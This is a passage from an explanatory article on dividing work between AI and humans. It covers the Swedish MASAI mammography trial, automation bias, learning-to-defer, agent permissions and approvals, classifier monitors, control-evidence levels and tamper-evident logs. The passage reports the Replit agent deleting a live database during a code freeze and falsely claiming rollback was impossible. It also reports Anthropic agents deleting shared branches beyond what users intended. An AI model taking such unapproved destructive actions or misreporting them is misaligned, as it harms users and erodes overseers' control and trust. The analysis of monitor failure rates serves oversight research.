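A second examiner in Detroit could now repeat the comparisons independently in little time. Howell said that a search request takes from an hour or two to a full eight-hour shift. At nine searches a year, the second examiner would need at most 72 hours a year to redo them all from scratch.

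## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: assigning readers by AI score

Breast screening clinics have far less time per case than Detroit's face examiners. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every breast X-ray (mammogram). But more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Researchers in Sweden tested whether they could use an AI score to decide which mammograms need a second reader. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, as is standard. For the other half, the mammograms were read in a workflow based on the score.

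### One reader or two

The software, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened after each score.

| Score | Radiologists | Computer marks on the image | Recall for more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
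| 1–7 | One | None | Radiologist decides |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | Radiologist decides |
| 10 | Two | Yes | Radiologists decide |
| 10, riskiest 1% of all examinations | Two | Yes | Recall, except for obvious false positives |

The marks highlight suspicious spots. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but saw the marks only after reading the images without them. They could then clear the woman, recall her, or send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The software never recalled anyone by itself.

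The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region, so the two readings were not independent. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. The software failed to produce a score in 0.7% of examinations, and those images went to two radiologists as usual.

### Results in three stages

Lång and colleagues reported a safety check on the first 80,000 women. They had feared that single reading might cut detection to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, in which case they could have stopped the trial. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), so at that stage it was evidence that detection had not fallen.

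*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

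| Measure | AI-supported | Standard | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (first 80,000) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2023 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (all) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2025 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2025 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 2025 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2026 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% | 2026 |

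Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, that saves nearly 1,000 hours.

The result on interval cancers is weaker than the table suggests. The AI group had 0.88 times as many as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The workflow met the study's criterion because the top of that interval was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Some news coverage, such as Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the study was not powered to show superiority.

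The last row of the table also needs some care. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 (338 + 82) in the AI group and 355 (262 + 93) in the control group. Randomisation should have made these totals similar. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the control group probably also had tumours still undetected after two years. Some would be found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding them would only have led to unnecessary treatment.

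Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the AI workflow, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The kinds of cancer they found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Allegretto says the team plans to follow the women into the next screening round, which should help show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

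### Why more cancers were found

Testing the software's outputs alone would mean checking how many known cancers get a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening got that score. A clinic can't predict its own results from that figure, because radiologists make the final decision and an output test doesn't measure what they decide. In MASAI, radiologists were told to recall the riskiest 1% except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

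MASAI tested the whole workflow, which is the comparison a clinic needs when deciding whether to adopt the system, but the results don't show which part of the workflow produced the benefit. The assignment rule probably didn't, because compared with standard reading it only removes second readers, and a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Something else must have more than made up for that loss, possibly the marks, the visible score, the recall instruction, or better concentration from reading fewer images.

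The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to look harder when they knew the score was 10 and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew it was 3. A third trial group, with readers assigned by score but shown no marks, could separate some of these effects. Allegretto reports that the team is taking a cheaper approach, running the same software on the control group's images to compare women with similar scores in both groups. Examinations with scores of 1–7 never had marks, so for them the comparison should show the combined effect of losing a second reader and knowing that the score is low.

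*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers two studies that tested other workflows. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about the same or slightly higher. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review pools these results with MASAI's but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. That seems right, since a clinic that wants to replace a radiologist can't rely on a trial in which a radiologist read every image.

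MASAI's results may not carry over to every clinic that copies its workflow. All the reading was done at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of the software and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women for further tests. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much if studies keep showing that it is safe.

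### A cancer with a low score

Lång and colleagues break down the first 244 cancers in the AI group by score.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Suppose a second reader would increase the number of cancers found by a tenth in every row. Double reading for scores of 8 and 9 would then take 6,351 more readings and find three more cancers. For scores of 1–7, it would take 30,464 more readings and probably find at most one more. If radiologists' time is limited, it makes sense to spend it on the examinations that score 10.

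But the table leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers had an AI score of 10 at the previous screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader. Many were probably invisible at the time, since other research found highly suspicious signs on the earlier images in only 20–30% of interval cancers.

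A woman with a visible cancer and a score of 3 is worse off than she would be under standard reading. Only one radiologist reads her images, without marks, and already knows that the software classified her as low-risk. The radiologist's error may therefore correlate with the software's, as two face examiners' errors can. Every image in MASAI still gets at least one reader, so c stays at 1 in the formula for remaining errors, but d may be lower for the cancers that the software scores too low.

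The total number of interval cancers did not rise, so any such losses were probably small or offset by gains elsewhere. Detection of one kind of tumour could still have worsened. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only main type that radiologists found less often in the AI group, with 31 cases against 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention a retrospective study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. Lång's team is now reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in hindsight.

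Random re-checks would work for a bank's refusals but are of little use here. A second reading of 5% of the examinations with scores of 1–7 would cover about 1,500 women. At one cancer per 5,000 examinations, the sample would most likely contain none. Running the software on old images from women who later turned out to have cancer, and counting the low scores, would be more informative. This output test gives a clinic a better idea of the score at which to switch from one reader to two.

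Clinics can also use the software only to add scrutiny. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version of ScreenTrustCAD in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. Two radiologists still read the examination of a woman with a low score, so the clinic doesn't save any readings.

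### Deliberately wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often radiologists caught wrong software suggestions, which MASAI did not measure. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40.

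| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to a detection rate but slightly too low, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

The two studies are compatible, although these figures are alarming next to MASAI's. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists received a complete answer that they could copy, while those in MASAI got a score and saw the AI's marks only after looking at the images themselves. The planted errors were also very frequent, at 30% of suggestions. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of images correctly overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the same radiologists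 would get 78.5% right, barely less than the 79.7% they would get with a perfect AI, and would still miss four out of five of the AI's mistakes. Good overall results therefore don't rule out a very low rate of detecting those mistakes.

MASAI's radiologists dismissed most of the software's highest-risk warnings, so they could clearly overrule it when it raised a false alarm. It is much less certain that they could do the same when it scored a patient's risk too low.

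Experience seems to help, though the studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings, whereas even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were badly misled. Both results support letting only experienced people read alone, as MASAI did, but neither shows that two years of experience is enough.

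### When a case should go to a person

MASAI's assignment rule depends almost entirely on the AI's score. A more general rule would also depend on how well each reviewer handles each kind of case. Computer scientists study such rules as "learning to defer", in which software learns from past decisions when to leave a case to the AI and when to pass it to a person.

An older approach sends reviewers every case where the AI is uncertain, which wastes their time if they find the same cases just as hard. Learning to defer sends a case to a person when the expected harm from the person's errors is lower than from the AI's. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does.

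In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) assign a cost of 1 to accepting a fraudster's application for a bank account and, in their main setting, 0.057 to refusing an honest customer's. Suppose an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the available analyst misses 20% of frauds and refuses 30% of honest applicants.

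- If the AI accepts, the expected cost is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100.
- If the AI refuses, it is 0.9 × 0.057 = 0.051.
- If the analyst decides, it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.057 = 0.035.

The analyst should get this case, provided her time is worth less than the 0.016 reduction in expected loss. If the chance of fraud is only 1%, the AI should decide, because accepting the application has an expected loss of 0.010, while the analyst's expected loss is 0.019, mostly from refusing honest people.

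### Four cases and two reviewers

Judging each case separately stops working when the best reviewer runs out of time. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, she gets every case. A bank with limited staff has to minimise the total instead:

total expected cost = sum over all cases i and reviewers j of C(i, j) × A(i, j)

C(i, j) is the expected cost if reviewer j decides case i. A(i, j) is 1 if reviewer j gets the case and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one reviewer, and no reviewer may get more cases than their quota.

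Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer can each take two of four cases. The figures in brackets are each reviewer's chance of getting the case wrong.

| Case | Harm if wrong | Senior's expected cost | Junior's expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | €50 (5%) | €80 (8%) | €30 |
| 2 | €1,000 | €200 (20%) | €500 (50%) | €300 |
| 3 | €4,000 | €400 (10%) | €480 (12%) | €80 |
| 4 | €2,000 | €100 (5%) | €300 (15%) | €200 |

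The senior reviewer is better at all four cases. Giving her all of them would cost €750 but exceed her quota. A manager might reasonably give her the two cases with the most at stake, 3 and 4, for a total of 400 + 100 + 80 + 500 = €1,080. Assigning the cases in order of arrival would give her cases 1 and 2 and cost less, at €1,030.

The best solution is to give the senior reviewer cases 2 and 4, where the difference between the reviewers is largest. The total is 200 + 100 + 80 + 480 = €860. Case 3 could do the most harm, but the junior reviewer handles it almost as well, so the senior reviewer's time is worth more elsewhere.

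If the senior reviewer had time for a third case, she would take case 3 and save another €80. Economists call this saving the shadow price of her time. Someone who finds the right price can assign hundreds of cases without comparing every possible combination. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that the best rule always gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a fixed price for that person's time. The example uses costs instead of accuracy, and any price between €80 and €200 for the senior reviewer's time gives her cases 2 and 4.

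The AI can be a third decision-maker with no quota. If its expected cost on case 1 were €60, it should decide that case even though the senior reviewer's expected cost is €50, because she can take only two cases and would save more on others.

### Simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues, several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system in which one model estimates the chance of fraud and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts within each analyst's quota.

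They tested the system on synthetic applications modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In their main cost setting with the lower alert rate, that cost was 4.58 per 100 alerts when the AI handled every alert, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random to the AI and the analysts, and 3.4 with the new system. In one of the six settings, the system did no better than random assignment because the model of the analysts could not predict which of them would be right.

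The 2024 system has to learn about its analysts before it starts assigning cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that needs no such training. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique in which a model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In principle, nobody has to retrain the system when the team changes.

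Wu and colleagues' software learns how well reviewers perform while it assigns them cases, and uses a running tally to keep each reviewer to a quota. Suppose a reviewer should get 25% of cases. Her tally rises by 0.75 when she gets a case and falls by 0.25 when she doesn't, though never below zero. A high tally makes the software less likely to assign her the next case. Quotas also help the software learn, because every reviewer keeps getting cases that provide evidence of their performance. In tests on images, text and bank data, some of which used human answers, the method consistently made fewer errors than random assignment with the same quotas.

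The method assumes that the right answer is known immediately after each decision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and think the method could be extended to delayed answers. In breast screening the delay can be two years, and by then the radiologist may have improved or left.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for changes in reviewers' accuracy as they work through cases. In its simulation, a reviewer might start at 80% accuracy, warm up to 95% and then decline towards 50%. The software learns to save reviewers for difficult cases and to rely more on the AI once they are tired. It performed better than methods that ignore fatigue, including when simulated reviewers tired in patterns that were not in its training data.

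Fatigue is simpler in the simulation than in real reviewers. Simulated reviewers tire only from the cases they receive and recover only when the session ends, so a lunch break has no effect. The result shows that accounting for fatigue would help if people tire roughly this way, but a hospital can't use it to determine when its own radiologists need to stop.

### Why reviewers' errors are hard to measure

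Researchers simulate reviewers because comparing real ones directly is rarely practical. Normally one person sees each case, so to compare nine analysts, a bank would need all nine to judge the same applications, which takes nine times the usual work. Alves and colleagues avoid this by fitting a single model to the whole team, so that data about one analyst informs the estimates for the others. They still gave the model about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with the right answers attached, and the results got worse when they gave it fewer.

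A radiologist can read thousands of examinations a year and still see too few cancers for a clinic to measure her miss rate precisely. Going by the rates in MASAI's control group, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year will see about 34 women with cancer. If she misses a quarter of them, the 95% margin of error on her miss rate is about 15 percentage points, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. To assign cases well, a clinic would also need to know how her miss rate varies with tumour type and breast density, which would take many more years of readings.

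Assigning cases by skill makes the problem worse once it starts. If the software sends one analyst only the cases she is good at, it collects no more data on how she would do on the rest. Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with a poor record, which is unfair if her employer uses that record to judge her. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance has changed.

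Assigning these cases at random raises expected costs, because some of them will go to a weaker reviewer than necessary. In the four-case example, choosing the senior reviewer's two cases at random would cost €1,055 on average instead of €860. If a bank assigned 5% of its cases randomly and the same proportions held, its expected costs would rise by about 1%.

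## AI agents at work: permissions and approval requests

In the Swedish trial, software scored the mammograms and radiologists decided what to do about them. An AI agent can carry out its decisions itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Tools can also give an agent access to files, a database or a payment service.

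The language model inside an agent only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text turns into an action. The model receives a description of each available tool and writes a structured request to use one, for example to refund €30 on a particular order. Other software executes the request and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next step.

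An organisation can intervene between an agent's request and its execution. Surapani and colleagues want software to check every request at that point, because broad access granted at the start is little evidence that a particular action is allowed. The check has to establish who is making the request (authentication) and whether they may take this action for this person and task (authorisation). An agent can pass the first test but fail the second. If an employee isn't allowed to see her colleagues' salaries, an agent working for her shouldn't fetch them either, even if its own account can open the payroll file.

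### Limiting what an agent can do

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and only the access its work requires, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. A separate identity lets the organisation distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's in the log, and cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

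Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gets a token with reduced permissions for each session. The token can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Anthropic has not yet settled whether an agent should have its own identity everywhere or inherit the permissions of the person it works for.

Within those permissions, an organisation can sort actions into tiers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes three settings users can choose for each action: always allow, needs approval, and block. The table applies these settings to an agent working on the loan database of the bank in the earlier examples.

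| Setting | The bank's agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Read application records; change a test copy | A mistake is easy to undo |
| Needs approval | Change or delete live records | A mistake could affect applicants |
| Block | Send customer data outside the bank; delete audit logs | The agent's work never requires it |

The six agencies would require human approval for actions where "the cost of error is high", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes them, such as deleting critical records. Their advice on logs is slightly more permissive than the table's. According to TechInformed, they recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it.

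Permission settings usually apply to each action separately. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that two permitted steps can together cause a breach. An agent may be allowed to read confidential records and to email clients, but an email sent straight after reading the records may disclose them. They propose software outside the agent that checks each new step in light of the earlier ones. The proposal is conceptual and is not supported by an experiment.

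### One database change

Suppose a bank employee asks the agent to remove duplicate loan applications.

1. The bank's software starts a session under the agent's own identity and records which employee asked for the work.
2. The agent reads the applications and finds 1,200 apparent duplicates. Reading needs no approval.
3. It writes a deletion command and runs it on a test copy, which also needs no approval.
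4. It requests the same deletion on the live database. The software holds the request and notifies the person responsible for the data.
5. The approver sees the exact command, the records it would delete and whether a backup exists. She notices that 40 of the "duplicates" are couples who applied separately from the same address, and refuses.
6. The agent corrects the command, which now covers 1,160 records, and she approves it.
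7. The software checks that the command about to run is the one she approved, runs it and logs the result.

The check in step 7 needs a precise definition of "the same command". *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), a proposal from a company that sells such software, suggests reducing each action to a standard description and computing a hash from it, which is a short code that changes if any part of the description changes. Approval is tied to that hash and lasts for a limited time. It also lapses if the target, policy, agent or session changes, so approving one deletion doesn't approve the next.

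A fingerprint protects only the details someone chose to include. Wang's standard description covers the tool, the operation, the systems touched and the target, but has no field for the number of records. If new applications arrived overnight and the approved command matched 1,300 records, the fingerprint might stay the same. The bank could avoid this by listing the record numbers in the target's description.

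The approver may also be ill or in a meeting, in which case the bank's software should leave the records unchanged. After four hours, say, it could send the request to a deputy, and after a day cancel the request and end the session. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* asks Australian government bodies to document such escalation routes in advance.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which software checks risky actions in place of the user. If the software refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, it shuts down.

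Treating silence as a refusal does the bank little harm here, since the duplicates stay for another day. It would be a poor rule for an agent that detects a stolen card at 3 a.m. In that case, the bank could let the agent freeze the card immediately, since staff can reverse the freeze in the morning, but require a person's approval to close the account.

### A deleted database and what Replit changed

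In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database without anyone's approval. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it to an AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him he could not roll the deletion back, but he recovered the data manually.

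Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for discussing changes without risking the live code. According to Masad, quoted in The Stack, Replit already had backups that could restore a whole project in one click. But according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about them, which may explain its wrong advice.

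The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. Kaptein and colleagues observe that instructions make an unwanted action less likely but can't prevent it. Separating the databases prevents it if the agent has no permissions on the live one. None of the three changes adds an approval request, which was probably sensible, since a user who had already approved many requests might have approved the deletion too.

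Anthropic has had smaller incidents of its own, which it records in an internal log. In one, an agent tried to restructure a live database. In another, someone asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it deleted branches on the shared server when the person may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help and went further than the user intended.

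Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions before they run. Reading files and editing files inside the project don't need its approval, but most other actions do. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier later stopped a command that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The example is useful, but successes selected by the company can't show how often the classifier fails.

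### What people do with approval requests

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%.

A rate that high could mean that nearly all the requests were safe. Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine, and it estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. The rate could also mean that users had stopped reading. A journalist describes something close to this in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He had the authority to refuse commands, but he often didn't understand what Claude Code wanted to do. He got tired of approving commands and gave it blanket permission for many of them.

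Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. This suggests that people do read when there is something worth reading, but the comparison is rough because a user may reject a safe plan for being slow or ugly.

Planted errors give better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

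In the published counts, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own company's systems, so the rate in real work may be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

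### From approving to interrupting

People who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude Code, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

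That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be the ones who stayed for 750 sessions, so individual users need not have changed their habits. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

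Unlike approval, interruption may also come too late to prevent an action. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but she can't react fast enough to stop a deletion that takes half a second. In its later article on containment, Anthropic adds that this kind of supervision requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice a problem, and that it gets harder when several agents work at once.

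In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied people who work with agents in a computational biology laboratory and described three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An approval box that offers only "yes" or "no" is poorly suited to all three.

### Every action, or only some

A company that sends every action to a person for approval may well satisfy the wording of a human oversight law without overseeing the agent effectively. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that overseers can disregard an output or stop the system, and an approval request lets them do both. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and a reviewer who behaves like Anthropic's testers will be missing most of the dangerous ones by mid-morning.

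Kaptein and colleagues conclude that approval is only one of the steps a control system can use. It is harder to decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer. Anthropic goes further and advises governments not to require approval of every action, since this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its experiment supports the point.

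If a person reviews only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, 1,000 actions produce eight requests. She could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes.

One objection is that somebody or something has to choose the right eight. In the terms used for the bank, reviewing everything makes c equal to 1, so at the testers' detection rate (d = 0.136), reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions. With a selector that finds 83% of the dangerous actions, reviewers catch more overall if d exceeds 0.136 / 0.83, or about 16%. But a reviewer who catches 90% when she reads everything would catch fewer with the selector, because it misses 17% of the dangerous actions.

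In Anthropic's own test, its classifier caught 83% of real cases of overeager behaviour. The test covered only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the classifier is a large improvement for people who had switched off approvals altogether, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

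In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up", for example, may not have agreed to a permanent deletion. A person might make the same mistake but can also ask a colleague what she meant.

Anthropic tries to keep the classifier's judgement independent by showing it the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. This is much like hiding the first face examiner's verdict from the second. However, the classifier described in March was itself a Claude model, so it may still share some of the agent's blind spots.

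An organisation that relies on a selector should therefore have people check a random sample of the actions the selector lets through. This check takes less work with agents than in most of the earlier cases, because software already records each action. Reviewers can discover a bad selector this way only after some harm has occurred, so a fixed rule should send irreversible actions to a person regardless of the selector's output.

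### Four levels of proof

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out four levels for judging whether a control, such as an approval step, deserves any trust. A control must pass each level before moving to the next. The right-hand column applies the levels to the bank's database, with an invented pass mark of 80%.

| Level | What someone must show | The bank's approval step |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Present | The control exists and is on record | The bank's procedures list an approval step for live deletions |
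| L1 Designed | A design review finds that it works outside the model's judgement and fails safely | The database rejects a deletion without valid approval, and unanswered requests expire |
| L2 Observed | Its measured performance meets a threshold fixed beforehand | Approvers catch at least 80% of planted bad deletions at their normal workload |
| L3 Verified | An independent party confirms the measurements | Auditors with their own reporting line check the test |

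A control that fails its L2 test stays at L1, however good its design. The team that runs a control can raise it no higher than L2 with its own measurements. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, a company may rely on the control only at L2 or above, and Srivastava expects L3.

According to the paper, human involvement "is not itself a control" and gets credit only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. For severe risks, a team's measurements of its own reviewers don't count. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, any claim of oversight fails outright.

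Claude Code's manual approvals would probably stop at L1. They do hold the action back, but a detection rate of 13.6% would fall below almost any reasonable threshold. The classifier has a better case for L2. Srivastava uses the lower end of the margin of error, which is about 87% for 937 out of 1,053, and Anthropic would have to show that it set a threshold below that before the test. For L3, Anthropic could point to Apollo Research, an outside company that tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Srivastava reserves the highest grade of independence for outsiders with no commercial dependence on the outcome, so the terms of Apollo's engagement matter.

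An invented example in the paper shows why a clean test may not be enough. An agent handles refunds, and a separate check on the company's server should reject any above a limit. Testers force 25 refunds over the limit and none goes through. With no failures in n independent trials, the top of the 95% interval for the failure rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With no failures in 25 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7%. The company decided beforehand to tolerate at most 10%, so whether the check works remains unresolved. An independent team then runs 60 trials, again without a failure. The upper limit falls to 6.0%, which is low enough for a small pilot but not for a general release, for which the paper would require a far lower limit.

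Srivastava says that nobody has validated the framework of levels empirically, and that a company with poor tests could satisfy all the framework's rules and still run an unsafe system.

Under R-BED, each piece of evidence applies to a particular configuration of model, tools, permissions and controls, and a major change to a part it depends on can invalidate it. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a company relying on that figure would need a new measurement if the classifier moved to a different model.

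## Tamper-evident logs: what a record can prove

If a regulator asks a year later whether anyone approved the agent's database deletion, the bank will produce its own log, though it has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. An administrator could have changed the approver's name, or the agent could have made a second deletion that never reached the log. Even a complete, unaltered log might lack a fact the regulator needs, such as whether the approver had the authority to approve the deletion.

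Several proposals from 2026 address these weaknesses. Unlike the EU AI Act, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for tamper-evidence, in its guidance to organisations that deploy agents.

### What an entry should contain

The table fills in a useful log entry for the mortgage applicant on parental leave.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
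|---|---|---|
| Time | Score 10:02, file opened 10:15, decision 10:22 | Whether the review came before the decision |
| System version | Credit model 4.2, with its colour thresholds | Whether the bank had tested this version |
| Input reference | A pointer to the application data | Whether the model had the right income |
| Output | Yellow | Whether the analyst departed from it |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, colour and current income | Whether she could have known about the leave |
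| Reviewer's identity and authority | Analyst 31, may approve up to €300,000 | Whether she could have approved the loan |
| Decision | Refused | What the bank did |
| Reason | Income too low for the policy limit | Whether the reason fits this case |

The field for what the reviewer saw is easy to leave out. If the log only points to the full application, an auditor may assume the analyst knew about the leave, even though her screen never showed it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, includes this field in its record of a human decision, along with the approver's authority and any changes the approver made.

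The record of an override needs more detail. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) would keep the original output, the exact changes and the reviewer's reason, and would mark whether the reviewer reworded the output or replaced the decision. Without that mark, an analyst who corrects the spelling in 50 letters could appear to have overridden the system 50 times.

The software should write each entry when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance recommends this over reconstructing the record after the work is finished.

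### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each log entry stores a short fingerprint, or hash, calculated from its own content and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry i = H(fingerprint of entry i − 1, content of entry i)

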